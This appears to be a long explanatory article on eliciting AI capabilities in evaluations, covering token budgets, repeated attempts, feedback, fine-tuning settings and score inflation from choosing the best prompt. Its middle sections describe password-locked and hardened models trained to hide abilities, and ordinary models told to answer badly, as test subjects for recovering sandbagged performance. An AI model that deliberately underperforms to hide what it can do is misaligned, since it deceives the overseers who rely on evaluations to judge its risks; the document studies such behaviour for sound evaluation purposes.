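| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

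On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the gains differed widely between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that there is little to gain beyond the usual budgets on the two software benchmarks. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro above 16 million tokens. The Terminal-Bench result is easier to misread. The benchmark limits the time for each task, with a median of 15 minutes and a maximum of 3.3 hours, and the figure of 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the 3.3-hour limit. The larger budget was only 1.4 times that figure, so a gain of 1.3 points is a steep rise. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget increases from 1 million to 10 million tokens, but does not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase.

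To decide whether a curve had levelled off, the researchers measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

A curve counted as level if its slope was below 1 point per tenfold increase. This is a strict standard, since for one model in one condition on Terminal-Bench, two late successes in 430 runs would make the curve count as rising.

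By this measure, Terminal-Bench scores were still rising for all six models. Scores on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks (short hacking exercises in which the agent must find a hidden string) were also still rising at 50 million tokens for all ten models tested. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably got stuck early, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

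Results were mixed on three benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, every model kept improving past the usual 64,000 tokens, but without feedback only Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. HealthBench was the only benchmark on which every model levelled off within the usual budget.

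### One long attempt or ten short ones

An evaluator can spend the same budget serially, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on several shorter independent ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt at the full budget with ten attempts at a tenth of it each. They scored the ten short attempts by pass@10.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget above which ten did better |
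|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |

An attempt has to be long enough to finish the task. If a task takes 3 million tokens, ten attempts of 1 million will all fail, while one attempt of 10 million may succeed. Questions that need no tools take far fewer tokens, so splitting the budget across several attempts starts to help at a much smaller total budget. Newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

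The HealthBench gain is probably too large. For this comparison, the researchers converted its continuous scores into passes and fails, and the grader, GPT-4o mini, was noisy. A task counts as solved if any of ten attempts passes, so one wrongly passed attempt can change the result, while a wrongly failed attempt often makes no difference. The researchers argue that the noise cancels out because the grader scored too high about as often as too low, but that would be true of an average, not of this measure.

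A model can be capable of a higher score than the one at which a single run levels off. On RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks, one long attempt typically stopped improving, but the best score kept rising as the number of independent attempts increased, according to joelbkr in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a 2026 post by METR staff. Agents can see their scores on most of these tasks, so a scaffold could run the attempts one after another and keep the best.

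Most of this benefit disappears without a way to recognise the best attempt. *InfoOrgBench* combined three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra by consensus or majority vote, which changed the mean score by −0.2 and +0.5 points respectively. Using the reference answer to pick the best run for each task raised the mean by 4.5 points.

### Whether feedback elicits ability or adds help

The effect of feedback varied widely across the benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the solve rate by 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 12.7 points without feedback and 16.0 points with it. Feedback made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

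It's debatable whether a score obtained with feedback still measures the model's ability. The model gets no hint about the solution and has to produce the correct answer itself, but learning that an answer is wrong still gives it information. Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to five equally likely answers. With one submission, it will be right 20% of the time. If the evaluator tells it to try again after every wrong answer, it will eventually be right 100% of the time, although it knows no more about the subject. The researchers removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam to prevent models from simply working through the listed options, but a model can also come up with a short list of possible answers and try each one.

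The condition without feedback has a similar problem, since a run counts as successful if any of its submissions is correct. A model that submitted all five answers would get full marks without identifying the correct one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

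The best criterion is whether the model's users could get the same feedback. A programmer can run tests, and an attacker can see whether an exploit worked, so withholding this information would make the evaluation less realistic. But nobody has an answer key to an open research question, so the extra 16 points on Humanity's Last Exam are better described as help if the score is supposed to show how well the model answers expert questions by itself.

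### Budgets and time horizons

AISI began testing larger budgets on hacking tasks with Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and models released from November 2025 onwards gained more than older ones. A run with the 50-million budget cost about $10 on average and at most $60, but a reliable estimate is expensive because it needs many tasks and several runs of each.

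Longer tasks need larger token budgets, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long one took millions. No model finished The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

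The token budget has a large effect on time horizons. The 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes with 80% probability. AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon on its hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. A 60% steeper trend would reduce that to about 2.9 months, although the two estimates cover different periods.

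The trend became steeper because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. The newer models also used fewer tokens, but only on four of the six benchmarks analyzed. A small token budget can hide a new model's gains on the tasks where it has improved most.

The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. An evaluator can estimate a horizon only if the model fails enough tasks to show where its success rate drops. In a July 2026 note on capability metrics, METR quotes another AISI post in which success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

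### When a larger budget makes little difference

In February 2026, METR compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.5 initially had 8 million tokens per task. Its performance in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off at that limit, which suggested the budget was too small. METR measured the time horizon again with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary result barely changed.

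So a curve can still be rising at the cap even when a larger budget wouldn't help. Agents in this test could see how many tokens they had left, and METR points out that an agent running out may submit many of its solutions right at the end. The curve then rises just before the cap, wherever the cap is. The only way to be sure whether a larger budget helps is to rerun the model with one, as METR did. This test covered only one model in one scaffold, though, so it doesn't rule out larger gains with other models or scaffolds.

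The budget of 8 million tokens was probably also large enough already. If an hour-long task takes millions of tokens, 8 million should cover many of the tasks Opus 4.5 could do. AISI's horizon estimates started from a cap of 2.5 million tokens, which cut off far more of the possible successes.

The explanation is different for HealthBench, where the models soon started repeating their answers and the scaffold ended the run. At most 0.5% of runs used up their budget, so the 10-million-token cap had little effect. On Terminal-Bench, 34% of runs without feedback ran out of tokens, so a larger budget could still help. It also matters whether an agent can check its work. An agent can run a program or try an exploit and then correct its mistakes, but it can't observe how a doctor's marking scheme will judge its advice. HealthBench scores may also be limited by what the models know, by the grader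 or by the scaffold, and the study can't separate these causes.

Agents sometimes don't use all the tokens they have. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to improve a small language model, but joelbkr reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several GPT-5 Codex models stopped after about two to four hours on average. Doubling the time limit would do little for these agents. Like the poem-writing agents that stopped early, they may need a better prompt instead.

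### Plotting score against expenditure

METR's July note treats an agent's score as a function of expenditure, *s*(*x*), where *x* can be tokens, time or money. If *s* hardly changes above some modest *x*, a single score is enough. If it keeps rising, an evaluator can report how quickly it rises, or how large *x* must be to reach a given score. The evaluator can also compare the agent with people by using METR's expenditure horizon, the largest amount of money at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same budget. Money is a useful unit for this comparison, but the total should include everything the agent uses, such as the cost of running its experiments.

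An evaluator can estimate the whole curve from one set of long runs, as McFadyen and colleagues did, or run the agent separately at each budget. METR warns that the two methods agree only if agents don't adapt to the budget they expect. A person with a week to finish a project starts differently from one who has a day. METR therefore recommends telling agents their budget and how they will be scored, although it isn't clear how much difference this makes in practice. In the power electronics study, the agent passed all four runs when the prompt still gave the limit as 115,000 tokens but the real limit was 230,000. This is slight evidence that the real limit mattered more there than the stated one.

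*APEX-Accounting* (2026) tested five models on the same tasks with budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50. Scores rose with the budget, most of all for models with expensive tokens, such as Claude Fable 5, which could afford very few for $1. At $50, the models used only 65% of their budgets on average, and the cap affected at most 17% of any model's runs. Within each budget, models scored lower on the tasks where they used more tokens, but this doesn't show that the extra tokens did harm, since models probably use more tokens and fail more often on harder tasks.

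The number of tokens a model uses is a poor guide to its ability. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a circuit layout benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million.

AISI and Irregular suggest using cost per success to choose a budget:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

The cost per successful task is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish anything. It falls as more attempts succeed, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. The model is most economical at the budget where this cost is lowest. But an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do may have to spend well beyond that budget, because the hardest tasks take longer to solve and cost more.

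A token budget that was enough for one generation of models may not suit the next. The newest model in the June study, Mythos Preview, was among the first to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December 2026 those two models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had solved a harder simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. An evaluator who tested all three only on an easier network, or with a budget too small for the harder one, could easily have missed this difference.

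## Fine-tuning and its training settings

An evaluator who has tried better prompts, other sampling settings and larger budgets may still fail to detect an ability the model has. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and the weights may favour a poor answer so strongly that no wording the evaluator thinks of will change it. Fine-tuning trains the finished model a little further, usually on examples of the task done well. If the model already has the ability, a small change to the weights can be enough to bring it out.

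In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are demonstrations, each of them a question with a good answer. The training program measures how unlikely the model finds the good answer, token by token:

loss = −Σ log *P*(token *t* | question, earlier tokens)

It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

new weight = old weight − *η* × slope of the loss

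where *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. One pass through all the demonstrations is an epoch.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory when there are billions of them. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) leave the original weights frozen and train a small addition instead. If *W* is one of the model's matrices of weights, the adapted matrix is

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) *BA*

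where *B* has only *r* columns, *A* has only *r* rows, and *α* is a constant that the evaluator picks. The rank, *r*, limits how complicated the change can be. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. Doubling *r* without touching *α* also halves the multiplier in front of *BA*, so an evaluator who compares ranks this way is changing two things at once.

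Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers but no demonstrations. The model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning can therefore bring out abilities that nobody can demonstrate, but the model must first produce some good answers by chance.

### Choosing the training settings

Most of these settings can go wrong in both directions:

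| Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | The model hardly changes | Training damages other abilities, or the model gives one answer to everything |
| Epochs | The model hasn't picked up the task | It memorises the demonstrations |
| Adapter rank | The adapter can't make the change needed | There are more weights to train, which makes memorising easier |
| Number of demonstrations | The result depends on which ones the evaluator picked | Training may start to teach the task |

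The quality of the demonstrations matters as well, since a model that learns to imitate mediocre answers will give mediocre answers.

Evaluators usually choose the settings with a sweep. They train a separate copy of the model at each combination of settings, score every copy on a tuning set, and run only the best one on the evaluation set. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ran a small sweep for each of 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks. They trained rank-8 adapters for five epochs at learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00005, and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. This took at least 4,392 training runs for 1,464 reported scores. They also tried the instruction-tuned models with and without their chat templates, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

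The number of epochs has to suit the number of demonstrations. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tried 256, 512 and 1,024 epochs with a single demonstration, and 4, 8 and 16 epochs with 64 demonstrations. In both cases the model saw between 256 and 1,024 examples, counting repeats. They chose the best setting by its test score, so their results are probably slightly too high.

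Learning rates don't carry over well from one training recipe to another. Greenblatt and colleagues used 0.0000015 for tasks with long answers and a tenth of that for multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues' highest rate was over 300 times the lower of these two, though part of this difference comes from using adapters and a different training algorithm.

### Models that hide a known ability

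Elicitation methods are hard to test on an ordinary model because nobody knows how well the model could have done. To avoid this problem, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password is the target, and an elicitation method succeeds if it reaches that score without the password.

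The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters and four tasks: programming, competition mathematics, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. On the three tasks with longer answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. A multiple-choice demonstration gives the model only one letter, which shows it less about how to answer than a worked solution does and is easier to memorise.

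With good demonstrations, fine-tuning came close to the password score on every task except code explanation. The password score on that task came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, whose explanations had become better than the reference explanations in the demonstrations. Fine-tuning on samples from that model closed most of the gap.

Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama 7B but often well short of their scores with the password, however many demonstrations they got. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. The problem is probably worse now, since on many tasks few people could write demonstrations as good as the best models' own work.

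When there are no good demonstrations, reinforcement learning may still work. The simplest method tested was expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the model answered 640 problems, a program picked the best 64 answers, and the model trained on them. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code explanation. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model that could solve hardly any problems.

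Reinforcement learning depends heavily on how often the model already solves the problems. If it solves 5% of them, a round of 640 answers contains about 32 correct ones, so half of the 64 training examples are correct. If it solves 0.1%, there is a 53% chance that a round contains no correct answers, and the model then trains on 64 wrong ones. Training on a few demonstrations of middling quality before reinforcement learning often helped the model reach a high score in fewer steps.

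Training also depends on accurate scoring. When GPT-3.5's ratings on a scale replaced a pass-or-fail test of each program, training went faster at first, but performance eventually fell because the top ratings didn't always go to correct programs.

These results may overstate how easily fine-tuning elicits hidden abilities in ordinary models. Greenblatt and colleagues had first trained the hidden behaviour to perform well on exactly these tasks, which may have made it easier to elicit than a naturally hidden ability. In a toy experiment with very small models, those whose ability was hidden from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as those whose ability was hidden only later.

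### Prompting can beat fine-tuning

Hofstätter and colleagues took up the same approach in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) with a harder kind of test model. Besides password-locked versions of the open model Mistral, they built hardened versions meant to resist elicitation. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, later ran several standard methods on these models as baselines. The accuracy, in per cent, was as follows, with the standard deviation over five training runs:

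| Test model | Five solved examples in the prompt | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8 | 39.2 ± 11.9 | 28.2 ± 17.1 |
| Password-locked, instruction-tuned | 51.4 | 21.5 ± 11.0 | 17.8 ± 4.2 |
| Hardened, base | 26.8 | 55.2 ± 5.2 | 58.4 ± 2.3 |
| Hardened, instruction-tuned | 28.1 | 34.0 ± 10.6 | 29.4 ± 10.7 |

Prompting easily outperformed fine-tuning on both password-locked models. Fine-tuning did better by about 30 points on one of the hardened models, and the difference on the other is too small to be sure of. An evaluator who assumed that training is always the stronger method would have badly underestimated the two password-locked models. As with MMLU, the likely explanation is that a multiple-choice demonstration carries little information and training on too few of them works poorly.

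Niyigaba and colleagues also tested ordinary models that had instructions to answer badly. These are the MMLU scores, with four demonstrations for each kind of fine-tuning:

| Model | No elicitation | Five solved examples | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 15.6 | 64.9 ± 5.2 | 68.1 ± 9.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 73.0 | 57.1 ± 10.9 | 63.6 ± 19.3 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 ± 6.4 | 62.4 ± 7.4 |
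| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5 | 20.0 | 74.5 ± 11.6 | Not reported |

Here fine-tuning did better on three of the four models, and solved examples did better on Qwen. LoRA was never far behind full fine-tuning, which is useful to know because it costs much less. (On the password-locked models above, it was actually ahead.)

The standard deviations are large. Full fine-tuning on Qwen averaged 63.6% with a standard deviation of 19.3 points, so a single run could easily have scored 45% or 80%. More demonstrations reduced this variation. With 16, Qwen averaged 73.8% and the standard deviation fell to 2.0 points. Mistral's average hardly changed between 4 and 16 demonstrations, but its standard deviation fell from 9.4 points to 3.3.

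"Four demonstrations" also slightly understates the data these results needed, because Niyigaba and colleagues chose the settings for every method on a pool of 400 held-out MMLU questions. An evaluator with only four labelled examples would have had to guess the learning rate.

### Giving every model the same training

Fine-tuning can also make comparisons between models fairer. Some models' training data looks much more like a given benchmark than others' does, even when it contains none of the test questions, so a model can lead because it has had more training on that kind of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, proposed fine-tuning all the models on the same task data before testing them. After that, MMLU performance followed the same trend with model size for older and newer models, so the newer models'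 apparent advantage came largely from more training on similar questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea, which they call train-before-test, on a large scale. Their 61 open models had up to 14 billion parameters and came from six families. They ranked the models on each of the 24 benchmarks and then checked how well the rankings agreed, using Kendall's tau:

*τ* = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

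A value of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. The average over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.52 without training, 0.61 with five solved examples in the prompt, and 0.76 after fine-tuning. If we ignore ties, two benchmarks agreed about which of two models was better 76% of the time before training and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks, which test roughly the same skill, ranked the models quite differently before training, and their agreement rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

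Benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions showed a similar improvement, from 0.51 to 0.80, so noise in small test sets can't be the only cause. The choice of benchmarks may have made the method look slightly better than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out five on which over a fifth of the models, mostly very small ones, didn't improve with training. They also left out one whose ranking of the models without training ran opposite to nearly all the others, though leaving it out works against their result.

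Better agreement doesn't mean that the ranking after fine-tuning is right for every purpose. Someone who wants to use a model as released should look at its score without fine-tuning, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The score after fine-tuning is for people who plan to adapt a model, or who want to know whether one developer's model has greater underlying ability or has simply had more relevant training.

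The same training can also produce different results depending on the data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small Qwen mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the dataset. All four datasets were reasonable choices, and the difference is larger than many of the gaps between models that people argue about.

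The alternative method needs only one labelled example. Reinforcement learning on that example first teaches the model the form of the task. The model then answers each benchmark question 32 times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. If a model gets a question right in 40% of attempts and scatters its mistakes over many different answers, training will push it towards getting the question right every time. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the most common answer is correct, so training will make the model wrong more consistently when that answer is wrong.

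Wang and Heckel tested whether training on a benchmark's own questions, without the answers, gives models an unfair advantage on those questions. They trained models on half of MATH-500 and found that scores on the two halves were nearly the same. They also found the method faster than supervised fine-tuning. For a very small model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, compared with 32 times for supervised fine-tuning. The method doesn't suit programming, because two correct programs rarely look alike, so a majority vote is of little use.

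### Whether training taught the ability

If a score rises after fine-tuning, the model may have already had the ability, or it may have just learned it. For prompts, Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask a model to translate French like a professional, but couldn't include a French dictionary. The same reasoning applies to training data, although it is harder to tell what a model has taken from a thousand examples than from one prompt.

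The amount of training data is the clearest evidence of whether training taught a model something new or drew out what it already knew. Four correct answers to questions with four options carry at most eight bits of information. In Niyigaba and colleagues' experiment, four demonstrations raised Mistral-24B's score from 24% to 68% on a benchmark covering subjects from physics to law. The model can't have learned physics and law from four answers, so it already had the knowledge. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 50,000 training examples per benchmark, which is enough to teach a model a good deal. This doesn't harm a ranking in which every model gets the same examples, but it makes the trained scores a poor measure of what each model could do before training.

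It also helps to plot the score against the number of demonstrations. A jump after a handful, followed by a plateau, suggests that training revealed an ability the model already had. A score that keeps climbing with more data looks more like learning. But this rule isn't reliable, because in the password experiments it took a few hundred demonstrations to recover the MMLU score, even though the model certainly had the ability.

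A transfer test, in which the evaluator trains on one subject and tests on another, avoids some of this problem. If demonstrations in biology raise the score in law, they can't have done so by teaching law. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained on one area of mathematics, performance in the other areas recovered completely, and this mostly held even when each area had its own password. Transfer on MMLU depended more on which subjects they used. Failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the second ability or may need separate demonstrations to show it.

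Training on poor demonstrations can also reveal a model's abilities. The locked models trained on Llama 7B's answers outperformed Llama 7B, so at least the difference must have come from the models themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues also saw small improvements on two of their four tasks when they trained on answers from the weak model that the locked model was already imitating. The locked model had nothing to learn from those answers, so the training probably just disrupted whatever was holding the ability back.

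Wang and Heckel apply the same reasoning to developers' own training. In published results, reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by 27 points on average. After Wang and Heckel gave all the models their one-example training, the lead almost disappeared. The base model had seen only one correct answer, so most of what the developers had added was probably practice at the task. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the reasoning of a much stronger model, kept its lead, so its training seems to have taught it more than practice at the task would. However, the tests cut replies off at 3,072 tokens, which may have held back the models that had learned to reason at length and caused some of the lost lead.

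For a safety evaluation, it may not matter much whether fine-tuning teaches a model a new capability or brings out one it already had. If a hundred examples are enough to make the model useful for something dangerous, anyone with the weights can supply them. The risk then depends on how much training is needed and how hard the examples are to get.

### When a training run fails

A fine-tuning run that doesn't raise the score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Wang and Heckel trained a small Qwen model to diagnose patients from their records, rewarding it only when its answer matched the majority vote among its own answers. It ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies and scored 25%, because the easiest way to earn the reward was to give the same answer every time. When training started with a labelled example, the same model adapted to the task.

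The evaluator can usually narrow down what went wrong by reading the trained model's replies. If the model can't reproduce even the demonstrations, it probably needs a higher learning rate or more epochs. If it reproduces them perfectly but does no better on new questions, it has probably memorised them, and more demonstrations or fewer epochs may help. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator should check how often the model earned any reward, since a model that never did had nothing to learn from. The evaluator also needs to do several runs with different demonstrations, because the results for Qwen3-32B varied widely.

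A more convincing check is to use the same recipe on a similar model with a known hidden ability. If the recipe doesn't bring out that ability, its failure on the model being evaluated means very little. If it does, a failure on the evaluated model is better evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested, but not proof, because a natural ability may be harder to bring out than one that researchers hid on purpose.

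Fine-tuning requires permission to train the model, and outside evaluators often have no access to the weights. Some companies offer fine-tuning as a service, which is enough for supervised training and simple methods like expert iteration, but Zhang and colleagues note that others don't easily allow it. Evaluators who can only write prompts can't tell in advance how much performance they are missing. Solved examples in the prompt worked better than training for Qwen3-32B, but for Llama 3.3 70B the same examples gave 20% where LoRA gave 74%.

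## How choosing the best setting inflates a score

An evaluator who tries several prompts, temperatures or budgets on the same items and reports the best result will usually report too high a score. This happens even if all the settings are equally good, because the best result is partly due to luck on those items.

Suppose twenty prompts each have a true accuracy of 60%, meaning that each would answer 60% of an endless supply of similar questions correctly. On a test of 200 items, the standard error of one prompt's score is

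√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

If the twenty results were independent, the best would average about 66.5%. The search would seem to add 6.5 points, but the winning prompt would still average 60% on 200 new items.

Results on the same items are not independent, though. An unusually easy set of items raises all twenty scores together and has no effect on which prompt wins. Only the errors that the prompts don't share can inflate the winner's score. If the scores of any two prompts have a correlation of *ρ*, then

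inflation ≈ *s* × *E*ₘ × √(1 − *ρ*)

where *s* is the standard error and *E*ₘ is the expected maximum of *m* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For twenty draws, *E*ₘ is 1.87. With a correlation of 0.7, the inflation falls to 3.5 × 1.87 × 0.55, or about 3.5 points. On a 200-item test, the number of settings has this effect:

| Settings tried | *E*ₘ | Inflation if independent, points | Inflation if *ρ* = 0.7, points |
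|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.7 | 4.8 |

The evaluator can use the formula without knowing *ρ*. For equally good prompts, *s*√(1 − *ρ*) equals √(*q*/(2*n*)), where *n* is the number of items and *q* is the share of items that exactly one of the two prompts gets right. In the example, a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about 29 such items out of 200.

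The formula assumes that the settings are equally good, that their scores are roughly normal and equally precise, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the evaluator drew up the list before seeing any results. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a version for settings that really do differ. If *u* is the unshared error, *s*√(1 − *ρ*), and *d* is the standard deviation of the settings' true accuracies, then

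inflation ≈ *E*ₘ × *u*² / √(*u*² + *d*²)

With *d* = 0, this is the same as the first formula. With *d* = 3 points, the inflation in the example falls from 3.5 to 1.9 points, and the winning prompt's true score is about 4.7 points above the average prompt's. So searching among very different prompts improves the true score more, and inflates the measured score less, than searching among near-copies.

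Leaderboards have the same problem, since a model reaches first place partly through luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the two models tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified, at 79.2%, scored about 0.9 points too high. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

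To get these figures, they drew thousands of random samples of tasks from each benchmark and found the winner of each sample. They then measured how much better that winner did on the sample than on the whole benchmark, and scaled the average difference down because the samples were smaller than the benchmark. Every model's result is included for each sampled task, so the method accounts for correlation between the models' results. An evaluator who has kept the item-by-item results could apply it to a fixed list of prompts. But on a leaderboard, it treats each entry as a fixed system, so it can't remove inflation from a developer tuning settings on the same tasks.

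### Tests on prompt optimisers

A prompt optimiser writes new prompts based on how the old ones scored, often on the same items for many rounds, so the simple formula no longer strictly applies. Hu and Tang measured the resulting inflation. They had small Qwen models write four new versions of their own instructions each round and keep the best one if it beat the current version on a set of tuning items. They also scored the prompts on 600 items not used in the search. In a pre-registered study, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher on the tuning items than on the unseen items when there were 16 tuning items, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256.

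They also ran GEPA, the optimiser that revises prompts after reading transcripts, with Qwen3.5-4B as the model being tested. These are the gains over the starting prompt with 16 items for comparing prompts:

| Task | Gain on the 16 items, points | Gain on 600 unseen items, points |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (sorting bank customers' requests) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
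| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points, so the score was less misleading than with the small set. But GEPA found no better prompts with the larger set, perhaps because scoring each prompt on a small set uses less of the budget and leaves more for trying new ones. MIPROv2 did benefit from more items. Its real gain on TREC was 11.4 points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16.

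Larger models have the same problem. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used the prompt optimizer GEPA on an agent built on GPT-5.4, with a reward between 0 and 1 for correct and well-cited answers. The best of seven prompts raised the average reward by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to choose it, but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics. In two more runs, the gain fell from 0.290 on the tuning tasks to 0.130 on the unseen ones, and from 0.147 to 0.112.

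Lumer and colleagues attribute the inflated score to choosing the prompt on a small sample with a noisy judge, rather than to memorisation. Nearly half of the winning prompt in the first run consisted of answers to training questions, but the 24 tasks used to choose the prompt covered different topics, so these answers could hardly have helped there. Even on the training questions, the prompt gained only 0.090.

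Rewards varied between tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.29, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.06. By a rough calculation, the best of seven equally good prompts would then score about 0.08 too high if their errors were independent. The winning prompt's reward was 0.093 higher on the 24 tuning tasks than on the 500 unseen ones. Its gain over the starting prompt differed by a further 0.03 because the starting prompt had done slightly worse on the tuning tasks than on the unseen ones. The 0.08 is a generous estimate because the prompts shared the same tasks, but luck could still explain most of the discrepancy.

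*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) found a less dramatic effect. Over 17 runs, the average gain was 7.9 points on the tuning items and 5.2 on the test items. In three of the 12 runs that improved on the tuning items, the test score fell, but only by one item each time. When the optimiser was given the test items as feedback, accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they were withheld, so letting an optimiser learn from the test can inflate a score far more than selecting a setting that did well by luck.

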